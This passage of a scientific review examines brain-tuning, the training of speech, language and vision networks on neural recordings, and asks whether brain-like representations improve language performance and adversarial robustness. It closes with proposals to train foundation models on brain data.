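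The averages over layers may make brain-tuning look more useful than it is. In the original models, the upper-middle layers are best at recognizing speech sounds and the last layers are much worse. If tuning repairs the last layers, the average rises even when the best layer, which an engineer would normally use, stays the same. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) therefore examined Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT layer by layer. Tuned and original models did about equally well at recognizing single words. The tuned models were better at recognizing phonemes and sentence types, with their last layers performing best. Those layers also became slightly worse at representing acoustic detail, while the early layers kept it.

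Moussa and Toneva consider this progression from sound to more complex features closer to the order of processing in the brain. Training the model's output to match fMRI recordings, mostly from language areas, changed where the model represents information.

It is less clear that the models understand meaning better, which is what the title of the 2024 paper suggests. The two tasks with the largest gains are mainly about sounds. One is to tell apart sentences that bring out a speaker's accent, sentences packed with many combinations of phonemes, and more natural sentences. Moussa and colleagues count this task as semantic, and point out that training on a text model's features helps most with the same two tasks. But those features also carry information about which words someone said, and a speech model that recognizes words better will get more phonemes right whether or not it represents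 what the words mean.

Other results support their interpretation more directly. Performance also improved on spoken requests, which depend more on meaning. Moussa and colleagues also measured how far apart a model places pairs of words. Speech models put "divine" closer to "divide", which sounds similar, than to "god", which is related in meaning. Brain-tuning narrowed this difference in the last layers. Vattikonda and colleagues found that features from their tuned models predicted numerical descriptions of word meaning better than the original features did, though the tuned features apparently lost some acoustic information.

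Whatever the models learned about meaning is unlikely to be an evolved prior, since nobody is born knowing English words. The listeners had to learn it, and a text model can learn much of it from written English.

### What brain data adds beyond other training

For Wav2vec 2.0, Moussa and colleagues replaced the fMRI responses with several other targets. The table combines their results with those of the 2025 experiment on several people.

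| Target of the additional training | Prediction of language areas | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI responses to the right audio | Clearly better than the original | Better on most tasks |
| fMRI responses assigned to the wrong audio | Worse than the original | Worse than the original |
| The audio itself, as in the first training | About the same | About the same |
| Features of a larger speech model | Worse than the original | Same or better, but usually below brain-tuning |
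| Features of Llama 2 | Better, but less than with fMRI | As good as brain-tuning, or slightly better, on phonemes and sentence type |

The comparison with scrambled fMRI shows that the pairing of sound and response matters. But training on scrambled targets made the model worse, as it did in some of Jain and colleagues' experiments with monkey recordings, so outperforming that control is a weak test. The original model, before any fine-tuning, is a stricter baseline, and brain-tuned models usually beat it too.

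Training on the audio alone rules out the simplest explanation, that the model improved because it was trained on more speech. That was already unlikely, because 6.4 hours is less than 0.7% of the 960 hours Wav2vec 2.0 had already been trained on.

For an engineer, the most important comparison is between fMRI recordings and Llama 2's features as training targets. In 2024, Llama 2's features produced slightly better scores on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most. In 2025, Moussa and Toneva found that brain-tuning with more fMRI data matched Llama 2 on those tasks. Llama 2's features take only some computation to produce, whereas the fMRI data took many hours of scanning. For these tasks, brain recordings provide useful training targets, but nothing that a good text model lacks.

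The benefit may also shrink as models grow. Moussa and colleagues found smaller gains in larger speech models when the amount of fMRI data stayed the same. A brain-tuned HuBERT with 90 million parameters nearly matched an original HuBERT with 320 million, so making the model bigger provides some of the same benefit as brain-tuning. Using less fMRI data also reduced the gains, which leaves open whether a large model would benefit from far more recordings.

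### Text models and brain misalignment

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, returned to text and ran the experiment in reverse. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters to predict brain activity badly, while keeping their ability to predict words. The loss was

L = 0.1 · L_language + 10 · L_brain,

and a gradient reversal layer sat between the model and the head that predicted the brain. The head learned to predict fMRI as well as it could, but the reversal flipped the sign of the training signal before it reached the model. The model therefore lost information that the head could use.

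The control went through the same procedure with the fMRI images in scrambled order, which left its match to the brain largely intact. Merlin and Toneva then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. The misaligned models did worse overall, most clearly in the BERT and Llama experiments. This shows that information useful for predicting brain activity overlaps with information useful for language. The original models had learned that information from text, so the result does not show that a model needs brain data to acquire it.

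They also brain-tuned the same three models on two fMRI datasets. In all six combinations, the brain-tuned model significantly outperformed the control. But the control differed from the brain-tuned model in having both scrambled recordings and gradient reversal, so either could have contributed to the result.

The results were less consistent against the original models, with brain-tuned models doing significantly better overall in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were BERT and GPT-2 tuned on the Harry Potter recordings, the smaller of the two datasets. The scores count how often one model significantly beats another, so they do not measure the size of the advantage.

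The speech experiments used only English, but Anuja Negi, Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues extended the idea to several languages in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (2025). Merlin and Toneva cite this work as evidence that brain data can improve a text model's performance on language tasks.

### From slow scans to fast recordings

Schwartz and colleagues found that tuning on MEG first sometimes helped a model predict fMRI. *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026) tested transfer in the harder direction, from a slow method to a fast one. Electrocorticography (ECoG) tracks activity within milliseconds through electrodes on the surface of the brain. Surgeons implant these electrodes only for medical reasons, so the datasets are small.

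Vaidya and colleagues fine-tuned WavLM on fMRI from three people, froze it, and fitted a linear map from its features to ECoG recordings from nine patients who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. The patients and the audio were new to the model. The fine-tuned features predicted the recordings better than WavLM's original features did, with the largest improvements in the auditory cortex.

fMRI images taken every two seconds can capture only fluctuations slower than 0.25 hertz, or one cycle every four seconds, but tuning on them also improved predictions of faster ECoG signals. The power of the prediction error fell by 1.16% below 0.25 hertz and by 0.60% above it. Tuning changes how the model represents each stretch of sound, and Vaidya and colleagues computed those representations 20 times a second for the ECoG predictions. A better representation can therefore improve predictions of fast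 signals even though the training data were slow.

They then halved the time resolution of the fMRI data to one value every four seconds, and the ECoG predictions were just as good. Most of the usable fMRI signal lies below 0.1 hertz, so little of it was lost. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of fMRI stories, and 176 of the 219 electrodes that responded to language showed this trend.

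These improvements are small, but they make it less likely that brain-tuned models only learn peculiarities of fMRI, such as the blood-flow response. Vaidya and colleagues did not tune a model on text features for comparison, so part of the improvement might have been possible without brain data. They also had uses such as brain–computer interfaces in mind, and tested only how well the models predict brain activity, not how well they perform language tasks.

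### Models built to predict brains

TRIBE, which Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns to predict fMRI responses from the features of existing AI models. According to Vaidya and colleagues, encoding models have mostly used pretrained networks as frozen feature extractors. In that design, the recordings change only the part that converts features into brain responses, so the pretrained networks cannot inherit any bias from the brain. A high prediction score shows that the features contain information related to brain activity, but it does not show that training on brain recordings has improved them.

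Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, built a system for the same purpose that does change the network supplying the features. It brain-tunes Wav2vec 2.0 with LoRA while training a small transformer that selects, for each brain region, which moments of speech matter. The predicted response of region i in person s has a shared part and a personal part:

ŷ = π(zᵢ) Φᵢ + ρ(zᵢ) Δᵢ,ₛ.

Here zᵢ summarizes the speech for that region. Φᵢ holds 100 response patterns common to everyone, and Δᵢ,ₛ holds 15 patterns that describe how one person differs. The functions π and ρ determine how strongly the current speech evokes each pattern.

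Moussa and Toneva trained RABBiT on six people watching the television series *Friends*, then tested it on 324 new people listening to stories. Without any data from these listeners, RABBiT predicted their average response in the auditory and temporal language areas better than TRIBE v2, a later version of TRIBE that is roughly 80 times larger than RABBiT. The two models were about equal in several frontal areas, and TRIBE v2 was better in one region near the midline of the brain. RABBiT could also adapt to a new person with as little as five minutes of their fMRI data, by adjusting about 115,000 parameters instead of the roughly 200 million in a standard linear model.

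When Moussa and Toneva froze Wav2vec 2.0 and trained only the rest of RABBiT, its predictions for new listeners dropped to about 60% of their previous accuracy. Replacing Wav2vec 2.0 with a speech model more than three times its size made hardly any difference. Training on the recordings had therefore improved the speech network's ability to predict brain responses in a way that using a larger network did not. We don't know whether the same change helps with language, because they evaluated RABBiT only on brain responses. They could find out by detaching the tuned speech network and testing it on the six tasks from 2024.

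## Whether matching brain activity makes a network work like a brain

Researchers who train networks on neural recordings assume that networks resembling the brain will also be more robust and compute more like a brain. They can test this assumption without such training by comparing many existing networks to see whether the more brain-like ones are also more robust. Most of the networks in these comparisons were never trained on recordings.

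### Adversarial attacks on monkey neurons

A network can hardly learn adversarial robustness from neurons that lack it, and it is difficult to test whether neurons have it. Researchers attack an artificial network by calculating how each pixel affects its output, which nobody can do for a brain. Random noise is a poor substitute because it is unlikely to include the few small changes that affect the response most.

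In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), Chong Guo, James DiCarlo and colleagues (not the team behind the EEG experiment) solved this problem by attacking a model of the neurons. They recorded from 21 sites in the IT cortex of one monkey, and repeated the following steps over six days:

1. They used a model to predict each site's response to a picture. At first this was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a readout for each site.
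2. For each site, they calculated the small change to a picture that should raise or lower the response most.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for a tenth of a second each and counted the spikes.
4. They retrained the model on the results and used it for the next day's attacks.

The sensitivity of a site is

s(ε) = (1/σ) · E[ max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ],

where r(x) is the response to picture x and δ is a change of size at most ε. The average E is over pictures, and σ is how much the site's response normally varies from picture to picture. The size ε is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A change of size 1, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each value by about two thirds of one of the 255 steps. When 50 people tried to spot changes of this size, they were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

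The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The gap with the adversarially trained networks may be larger than measured. Chong Guo and colleagues could calculate the attacks on the networks exactly, but their attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model and may have missed the most effective changes. As the model improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold.

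Slightly larger changes could reverse a site's preferences. On average, a change of size 4 made a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. With changes of size 10, pictures from the least preferred category evoked 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourites. Chong Guo and colleagues called it an apparent paradox that perception seems so robust when the neurons behind it are so sensitive. They suggested that primate vision may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain corrects such errors across the population of IT neurons or in a later area.

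In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) accept the measurements but reject the paradox, which they argue arises only if a few IT neurons determine which category the monkey sees. If the category depends on many neurons, the robustness of any single one is neither necessary nor sufficient for robust perception. Suppose a later area averages the responses of 100 equally active neurons. Doubling one neuron's response raises the average by only 1%, while raising every response by 5% raises the average by 5%, even though no single neuron's response changes much.

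This objection is sound, since each attack targeted one site and the monkey only had to keep its eyes still. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the pictures did not fool the monkey, which is plausible but untested. Settling the question would require attacks on the whole population and a task that reveals what the monkey sees.

The usual argument for copying IT treats the primate brain as the standard for adversarial robustness. The measurements still weaken this argument, because adversarial training had already reached that standard at the level of single units without neural data. This kind of robustness is also hard to transfer in practice. A typical recording session covers a few thousand distinct photographs and almost no pairs that differ by a tiny change, so a network can fit the recordings closely while its response to tiny changes remains almost unconstrained.

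Copying the brain's wiring does not guarantee adversarial robustness. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) tested FlyNet, a network built on the fly's measured connections. FlyNet withstood common video corruptions but not attacks optimized to fool it. One of these attacks used no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot explain the result. A real fly might do better, because FlyNet leaves out spiking, changes in synapses and chemical signals that adjust how neurons work.

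### Equal prediction scores, different mechanisms

A network can also predict brain activity well while using different features from the brain. Suppose skin texture and the outline of a face always appear together in photographs. A model that predicts activity in a face area from texture will then get the same score as one that predicts it from outlines, although at most one of them uses the same feature as the brain. To tell the models apart, researchers have to change the texture while keeping the outline the same.

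McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used adversarial attacks to make such changes. They froze 14 ordinary networks and several versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training, then fitted linear readouts to fMRI responses from four people viewing 1,000 photographs. The responses came from three brain areas, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and places respectively. All the models predicted the responses about equally well.

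They then searched for changes of size 5 that would most alter each model's predicted response. In a pilot experiment, people could not see changes this small. The ordinary models' predictions changed a lot, sometimes moving outside the range of responses to real photographs, while random noise of the same size had hardly any effect. The adversarially trained models' predictions changed much less.

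A change that disrupted one ordinary model usually had little effect on the others. To check whether this held beyond the single most effective change, McNeal and Ratan Murty examined all of each model's sensitive directions. A small change δ shifts the predicted responses of 50 voxels by approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each pixel affects each voxel. The leading singular vectors of J give the pixel patterns with the largest effects. These patterns were almost perpendicular between ordinary models, while the adversarially trained models had more in common with one another.

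McNeal and Ratan Murty also asked how much a picture had to change to shift each model's prediction by a fixed amount. The adversarially trained models needed large, visible changes that made sense to a human observer. For instance, changes designed to raise the predicted response of the face area made a picture look more like a face. Changes designed for ordinary models looked like faint noise.

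The researchers took no new brain measurements, so they could not check which model was right. They treat instability as a departure from the brain, but the monkey experiment makes that less certain, because IT sites responded strongly to changes of similar size. However, an fMRI voxel averages over many neurons, so it may be steadier than any one site. The disagreement between models is stronger evidence of a departure, because two models that are sensitive to unrelated patterns cannot both have the brain's sensitivities, however well they predict its responses to photographs.

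This matters for experiments that regularize a classifier with predicted neural responses instead of recorded ones, as Li and colleagues did with mice and Safarani and colleagues did with monkeys. Two predictive models with the same score could give the classifier different sensitivities, some of which would come from the predictive model rather than the animal. The risk may be smaller in these experiments because the teams trained their predictive models on the recordings instead of fitting readouts to frozen networks, but a good prediction score does not rule it out.

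Another test compares how a brain and a network separate two categories. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), Qian, Geisler and Wei used recordings from areas V4 and IT of two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures in eight categories, with 100 neurons from each animal. For a pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in neural activity space that best separates the two. Each picture's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how car-like or plane-like the activity is. They did the same with a network's activity and correlated the two sets of positions within each category. The correlation is high if the cars that produce the most plane-like activity in the network also tend to do so in the monkey.

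Noise lowers such correlations, so Qian and colleagues split each set of neurons or network units in half and divided by the agreement between the halves. If a brain and a network correlate at 0.2, and the two halves of each correlate at 0.5, the corrected value is 0.4. These are the corrected averages:

| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
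| 43 networks trained on ImageNet with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Among the 43 networks, those that classified ImageNet more accurately resembled the monkeys less (correlation −0.70). Adversarial training made networks more similar to one another but no more similar to the monkeys. Adversarially trained networks seem to become robust in a common way that differs from what happens in V4 and IT.

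The benchmark of 0.57 comes from a single pair of monkeys, with V4 and IT combined. For IT alone, the monkeys agreed at only 0.41. The monkeys were only looking at the pictures, and their "decisions" come from a linear classifier that the researchers fitted to the neural activity. A monkey's own brain might read the same activity differently.

Adversarially trained networks do better on other measures. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes an adversarially trained AlexNet that ranked third of 450 models at predicting a set of recordings from V2. This is compatible with Qian and colleagues' result, because a linear prediction score covers everything the neurons respond to, while their measure covers only what separates two categories, and in later areas. Whether a network counts as brain-like therefore depends on the area and the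 measure.

How well a network matches brain activity also depends on when the activity is measured. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compared networks with recordings from 131 IT sites in two monkeys watching 300-millisecond videos. Networks without recurrence predicted the responses fairly well between about 90 and 180 milliseconds, but much worse between 480 and 570. Recurrent networks did about the same. A score averaged over the whole response would partly hide this failure, just as the mouse model's good predictions did not reveal the unnatural stages that Bertram and colleagues found inside it.

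In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested 47 vision models using a measure based on how brain regions relate to one another. They used fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. On ordinary measures, very different models scored about equally, including one trained to predict hidden parts of videos, one trained to match pictures with captions and one trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. With a linear readout, several models predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain responses did.

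Höfling and colleagues then compared each model with 19 visual regions at once. One person's V1 resembles another person's V1 most, V2 somewhat less, and distant regions less still. These similarities form a profile that is stable from person to person and differs between regions. A model of V1 should have the V1 profile as well as a high V1 score. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

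| Compared with another person's | V1 | V2 | Face area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Both models score 0.5 on V1. Model A's profile has a correlation of 1 with the human profile, and model B's has a correlation of −0.69. Model B contains features that help predict V1, but it is no more a model of V1 than of the face area.

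In the real data, no model's profiles matched those of human brains as closely as the human profiles matched each other, and the model with the best prediction score for a region often did not have the best-matching profile. A correlation between profiles ignores their overall level, so model A would pass a test based on profiles alone even if all its scores were tiny. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a model to do well on both prediction score and profile match. The video-prediction models, which had the highest scores overall, failed this combined test for most regions. Höfling and colleagues also distinguish a tool, which only has to predict neural responses, from a computational model, which should work in a similar way to the brain, and most prediction scores can show only that a network is a good tool.

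### Brain-likeness and robustness across networks

If resembling the brain made networks more robust, brain-like networks should be harder to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 vision networks from Brain-Score, a public collection of benchmarks for comparing models with primate vision. They sorted 106 benchmarks into three groups and averaged each network's scores within each group. They then attacked each network with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

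| Average score | Largest share of variance in robustness explained | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Match to neural recordings | 13% | 0.36 |
| Match to human behaviour | 7.1% | 0.27 |
| Performance on engineering tests | 27% | 0.52 |

Robustness had a weak but statistically significant link to resemblance to neural recordings at all three attack strengths, while its link to resemblance in behaviour was significant only for the weakest attack. Ordinary engineering tests, such as recognizing low-contrast pictures, predicted robustness better than either kind of resemblance to the brain.

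Some individual benchmarks tracked robustness much more closely than the averages did. Robust networks tended to predict V1 and V2 responses to textures well, and to classify pictures by shape when shape and texture conflicted. This preference for shape fits what Shao and colleagues found in networks guided by human fMRI.

The direction of the first link, between robustness and the V2 score, is uncertain. Adversarial training makes a network robust and, at least in the AlexNet example, improves its predictions of V2. If several of the 118 networks were trained this way, robustness and the V2 score would rise together even if matching V2 did not improve robustness.

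Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out seven networks with a simulated V1 as their first stage, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. They suspect that misleading gradients had made such networks look more robust than they were in earlier tests, which is a reason to be cautious about the evidence for brain-inspired designs. But leaving these networks out also removed some of the few that were deliberately designed to be brain-like, which are the most relevant here.

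The Mouse vs. AI competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference scored robustness and neural match on the same task. Mice and artificial agents both had to find a sphere in a virtual landscape. In the robustness track, an agent's score was the average of its success rates in normal conditions and in conditions such as fog or altered lighting. In the neural track, the score depended on how well a linear readout of the agent's activity predicted the activity of more than 19,000 neurons in the mice's visual cortex.

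One team won both tracks, but with different networks. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* that the most robust network had only two convolutional layers and 1.4 million parameters. It reached the sphere 96.8% of the time in normal conditions and 94.0% in altered ones, for a score of 95.4%. A 24-layer network fell from 81% to 51%. The network that won the neural track had 16 convolutional layers and 17.8 million parameters.

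Pham and colleagues conclude that a network needs simplicity to be robust and capacity to match neural activity well. The evidence that matching needs capacity is thin. On the neural track, the large network scored 0.1517 and a version of the small one scored 0.1451. That difference of 0.0066 is only slightly larger than the differences of up to 0.0050 between versions of the large network saved at different points in training. The gap was clearer on the robustness track, where most versions of the large network scored 89–91%. A safer reading is that two networks can match mouse neurons about equally well and still differ noticeably in robustness.

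The small network also got much of its robustness from rescaling the input to a standard brightness and contrast, an ordinary engineering step that raised its score from 91.8% to 95.4%. Pham and colleagues trained both networks on the game without using the recordings.

Robust networks do not necessarily see categories as people do, either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on pictures about which two of them disagreed. To make such a picture, they chose a category for each classifier, say a lion for the first and a container ship for the second. An evolutionary search then adjusted the input of an image generator to minimize

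L = −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(ship),

which is close to zero only when each classifier is almost certain of its own answer. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of other people matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because each choice agrees with one of the two competing classifiers and disagrees with the other. However, one classifier could have matched people much more often than the rest, and none did. In a simulation where people judged the pictures as one of the classifiers did, that classifier matched them more than 85% of the time.

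The fairer comparison is with networks that were not used to make the pictures. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgements on average, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Classifiers that were more robust did not agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues stress that this is not a failure of robustness in the technical sense. Adversarial training only requires a network's answer to stay the same when someone slightly alters a natural photograph. It does not directly constrain the network's answers to pictures far from any photograph, and many of the generated pictures are strange. The researchers also cite several experiments in which pictures designed to change a robust network's response had similar effects on people or monkey neurons. Robust networks therefore share some of the sensitivities of biological vision but draw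 different boundaries between categories.

### Brain-like representations without brain data

A network can also come to resemble the brain without any recordings in its training. Mehta and Bonner showed this using coarse labels in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. To make the labels, they took a trained network's activity for every ImageNet photograph and found the directions along which it varied most. Splitting the photographs in half along each of the first three directions gives 2³ = 8 categories.

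Besides matching the brain well, networks trained on eight categories matched human judgements of similarity more closely than networks trained on 1,000 categories did. The judgements came from about 12,000 people, who picked the odd one out of three objects 4.7 million times in all. An eight-category network matched the resulting similarities between 1,854 kinds of object better than every other model tested, including large models trained on far more pictures. It matched people's judgements better than the 1,000-category network did for 82% of the objects.

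Even with only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the usual number, a network trained on the coarse labels matched human judgements better than one trained on the full set with 1,000 categories. This looks like the effect of a good prior, although part of it came from CLIP, the network that supplied the labels, which had itself learned from a huge collection of pictures and captions.

Mehta and Bonner therefore also defined eight categories by hand, combining three distinctions: natural or artificial, large or small, and indoor or outdoor. They chose these because neuroscientists already knew that later visual areas are organized along such lines, so training drew on knowledge of the brain through a three-bit label for each picture. A network trained on these categories matched human fMRI about as well as the 1,000-category network and matched human judgements better, though it did slightly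 worse than the network trained on CLIP's labels.

Not every coarse division works. When Mehta and Bonner derived the categories from raw pixels, the networks matched the brain's later areas less well than an untrained network did. This supports the earlier argument that pixels cannot stand in for later areas, although they did for mouse V1.

Training a network on well-chosen labels can also make it match activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex well, so a better match after training on recordings does not show that the network needed the recordings.

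### From comparing networks to changing them

Comparing existing networks is a good way to refute general claims, because a few clear exceptions are enough. The ordinary networks that McNeal and Ratan Murty tested predict brain activity well but are still fragile, so good prediction does not guarantee robustness. Robustness does not guarantee human-like vision either, since the classifiers in Reznik and colleagues' experiment are robust but disagree with people about categories.

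We can learn much less from such comparisons about what would happen if someone made a network more brain-like. The correlation can be weak even if training would have a strong effect. Suppose that one eighth of the variation in neural scores came from a feature that completely determined robustness, and the rest came from features unrelated to it. Neural scores would then explain 12.5% of the variance in robustness, close to the 13% that Hoak and colleagues found. Training that strengthened that feature would still make a network robust.

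A strong correlation can also mislead, as Shao and colleagues found when they trained networks to rely on a middle band of spatial frequencies.

Learning what training on neural recordings does requires training networks on them, as Dapello and colleagues did with monkey IT, and comparing the results with proper controls. The newer measures could make such experiments more informative. If aligning a network with one monkey's IT raised its decision variable correlation with a different monkey, general regularization would be an unlikely explanation, because adversarial training made networks far more robust without raising that correlation.

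## Proposals to train general AI systems on brain data

Experiments so far have mostly used fairly small networks and narrow tasks, such as labelling photographs. Two proposals would extend the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mineault and colleagues assess seven ideas in their survey, including copying the brain's sensory representations and fine-tuning AI on brain data. Maël Donoso of Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne goes further in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, first released in January 2026, suggesting that human brain data could improve how foundation models perceive, judge and reason. Donoso's proposal is purely theoretical, and Mineault and colleagues tested only part of theirs, in small simulations.

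### Robust representations from digital twins

Mineault and colleagues would build a digital twin of an animal's sensory system, study how it forms robust representations, and put those representations into AI systems. To estimate how many recordings this would take, they gathered results from ten studies of visual cortex and fitted the curve

FEVE = σ(a log t + c).

FEVE is the fraction of explainable variance explained, t is the recording time, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. By this estimate, a twin would reach 80% FEVE after 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. They caution that the studies used different pictures and methods, and usually tested the twins on the same kind of picture used in training.

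These times are for predicting individual neurons. The reusable shared core learns much more slowly. In one mouse dataset, the slope a was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. With natural logarithms, raising a score from 70% to 80% would take 1.6 times as much data for the readout but about 36 times as much for the core. Data for the core can come from many animals, which makes this requirement easier to meet, but OmniMouse also needed many more sessions for modest gains.

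Like Safarani and colleagues, Mineault and colleagues tested whether one artificial network can pass its robustness to another. They trained a "teacher" to resist adversarial attacks, then trained "students" to match its labels and the similarities between its responses to unaltered examples. On a simple digit-recognition task with little training data, students that learned only the labels were right 45% of the time under attack. Matching the similarities raised this to 62%, but ordinary adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one more percentage point. Even that could be useful, since they estimate that one point of robustness can otherwise require about twice the computation.

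The benefit also depended on clean data. On CIFAR-10, adding noise worth 5% or 10% of the teacher's activity shrank and eventually eliminated the gain. Single neurons are far noisier than that, although a good digital twin removes much of the noise. Mineault and colleagues conclude that training directly on recordings can make AI robust only under narrow conditions, and they put more hope in learning the brain's principles and designing new algorithms around them.

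### Supervising the process of thought

Foundation models learn mostly from the finished products of human thought, such as text and ratings. A model can learn to reproduce these using a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar situations. Process supervision is meant to prevent this by training a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer. People usually have to write or check those steps, which is slow and expensive, so Mineault and colleagues suggest using brain recordings instead.

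For example, a language model might generate hidden "brain tokens" that match the brain activity of a person working on the same problem, then use them to write its answer. A Go program might learn to examine possible moves about as often as a human player appears to, based on the player's brain activity. The method would be most useful where people cannot easily explain what they do, as with social intuition, or where a hidden state such as intent matters more than behaviour.

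Because brain data are noisy, Mineault and colleagues expect to need at least tens of hours of recordings from each person, and ideally hundreds. They know of no case where training on brain data has clearly succeeded on a problem relevant to AI safety. In one attempt they cite, fine-tuning language models on fMRI from people making moral decisions had no effect, possibly because there was too little data.

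They also set a condition for collecting large datasets. Recordings must either reveal something that behaviour cannot, or provide more information per dollar. For the second option they compared how fast information comes out of people and out of brain–computer interfaces:

| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech, averaged over many languages | 39 |
| Overt behaviour in general, by a lower estimate | At most 10 |
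| Speech decoded from electrodes in the brain | 8.7–13.3 |
| Text decoded from fMRI | 7.0 |
| Free spelling decoded from ordinary EEG | 1.3 |

On these figures, electrodes roughly match behaviour and fMRI comes close, though scanning costs much more than asking people questions online. But the figures don't show how much recordings add to behavioural data, which matters more. The speech decoders recover what a person was trying to say, and someone who can speak could simply have said it, so a high decoding rate shows how much the recordings overlap with behaviour.

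### Brain-trained foundation models

Donoso's argument compares a person's brain activity over time, B(t), with their observable actions, A(t), and recordings of their brain activity, B*(t). All voluntary actions come from brain activity, so B(t) contains more than A(t). Donoso hypothesizes that B*(t), although incomplete, captures some of what A(t) lacks. For instance, a written sentence shows which word the writer chose, but a recording might also show how confident the writer felt and how seriously they considered an alternative.

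Donoso groups the useful signals into four levels and matches each to a weakness of current models:

| Level | Examples of brain regions | What the signals might show | Weakness they might address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visual and auditory cortex | How people represent sights and sounds | Fragile perception |
| Valuation | Ventral striatum, ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Reward, value, confidence | Imperfect fit with human values |
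| Execution | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex | Which rule a person is following, whether to try another | Limited planning and reasoning |
| Integration | Language areas, temporo-parietal junction | Meaning, other people's intentions | Shallow concepts |

Existing work, including brain-tuning, is mostly about perception and language. For valuation, Donoso proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain". It extends a standard method in which people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the main model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Donoso adds a neural term, so that training maximizes the average of

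r(x, y) + αB_valuation(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the request, y is the model's output, r is the predicted rating and B_valuation is a number derived from brain activity. The last term keeps the trained model π close to an earlier version, π_ref. Suppose one output has an r of 1.2 and a B_valuation of 0.2, and another has an r of 1.0 and a B_valuation of 0.8. With α = 0.5, and ignoring the last term, their totals are 1.3 and 1.4, so adding B_valuation reverses the raters' predicted preference.

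Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on what the signal means, which is hard to establish. Donoso's survey links the ventral striatum to expected reward, novelty, effort and the confirmation of a new rule. If the signal partly reflects novelty, training on it could favour surprising answers over correct ones. Donoso acknowledges that inferring a mental process from activity in one region is not straightforward, and suggests measuring related variables at the same time to separate them.

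For execution, Donoso proposes "chain of thought from human brain" for models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. A step would score lower if brain signals from a person working through the same problem suggested that the current line of reasoning was unreliable. Because people can spend days on a hard problem but a scan lasts an hour or two, Donoso suggests breaking long problems into short ones, and leaves open whether the signals would generalize.

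Neither method requires a scanner to run the finished model, or for every output during training. As in several of the vision experiments, a predictive model would supply the missing neural signals. Donoso suggests starting with existing brain models, such as Meta's TRIBE v2. But TRIBE relies on existing AI models, so its signals would come partly from those models rather than from brains.

Donoso does not claim that existing datasets are large enough, or that anyone knows how performance would grow with more data. Some early evidence supports the general idea. Several teams have used EEG signals of reward or error to train robots, and Donoso cites a 2026 experiment that used EEG to align an image-generation model's outputs with people's preferences.

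### What recordings add to behaviour

It is almost certain that recordings contain something absent from actions, because they contain heartbeats, head movements and stray thoughts. What matters is whether the extra content is useful. If V is what the model should learn, such as which of two answers people would prefer on reflection, the value of the recordings is

I(V; B* | A),

the information they provide about V to someone who already has the behavioural data.

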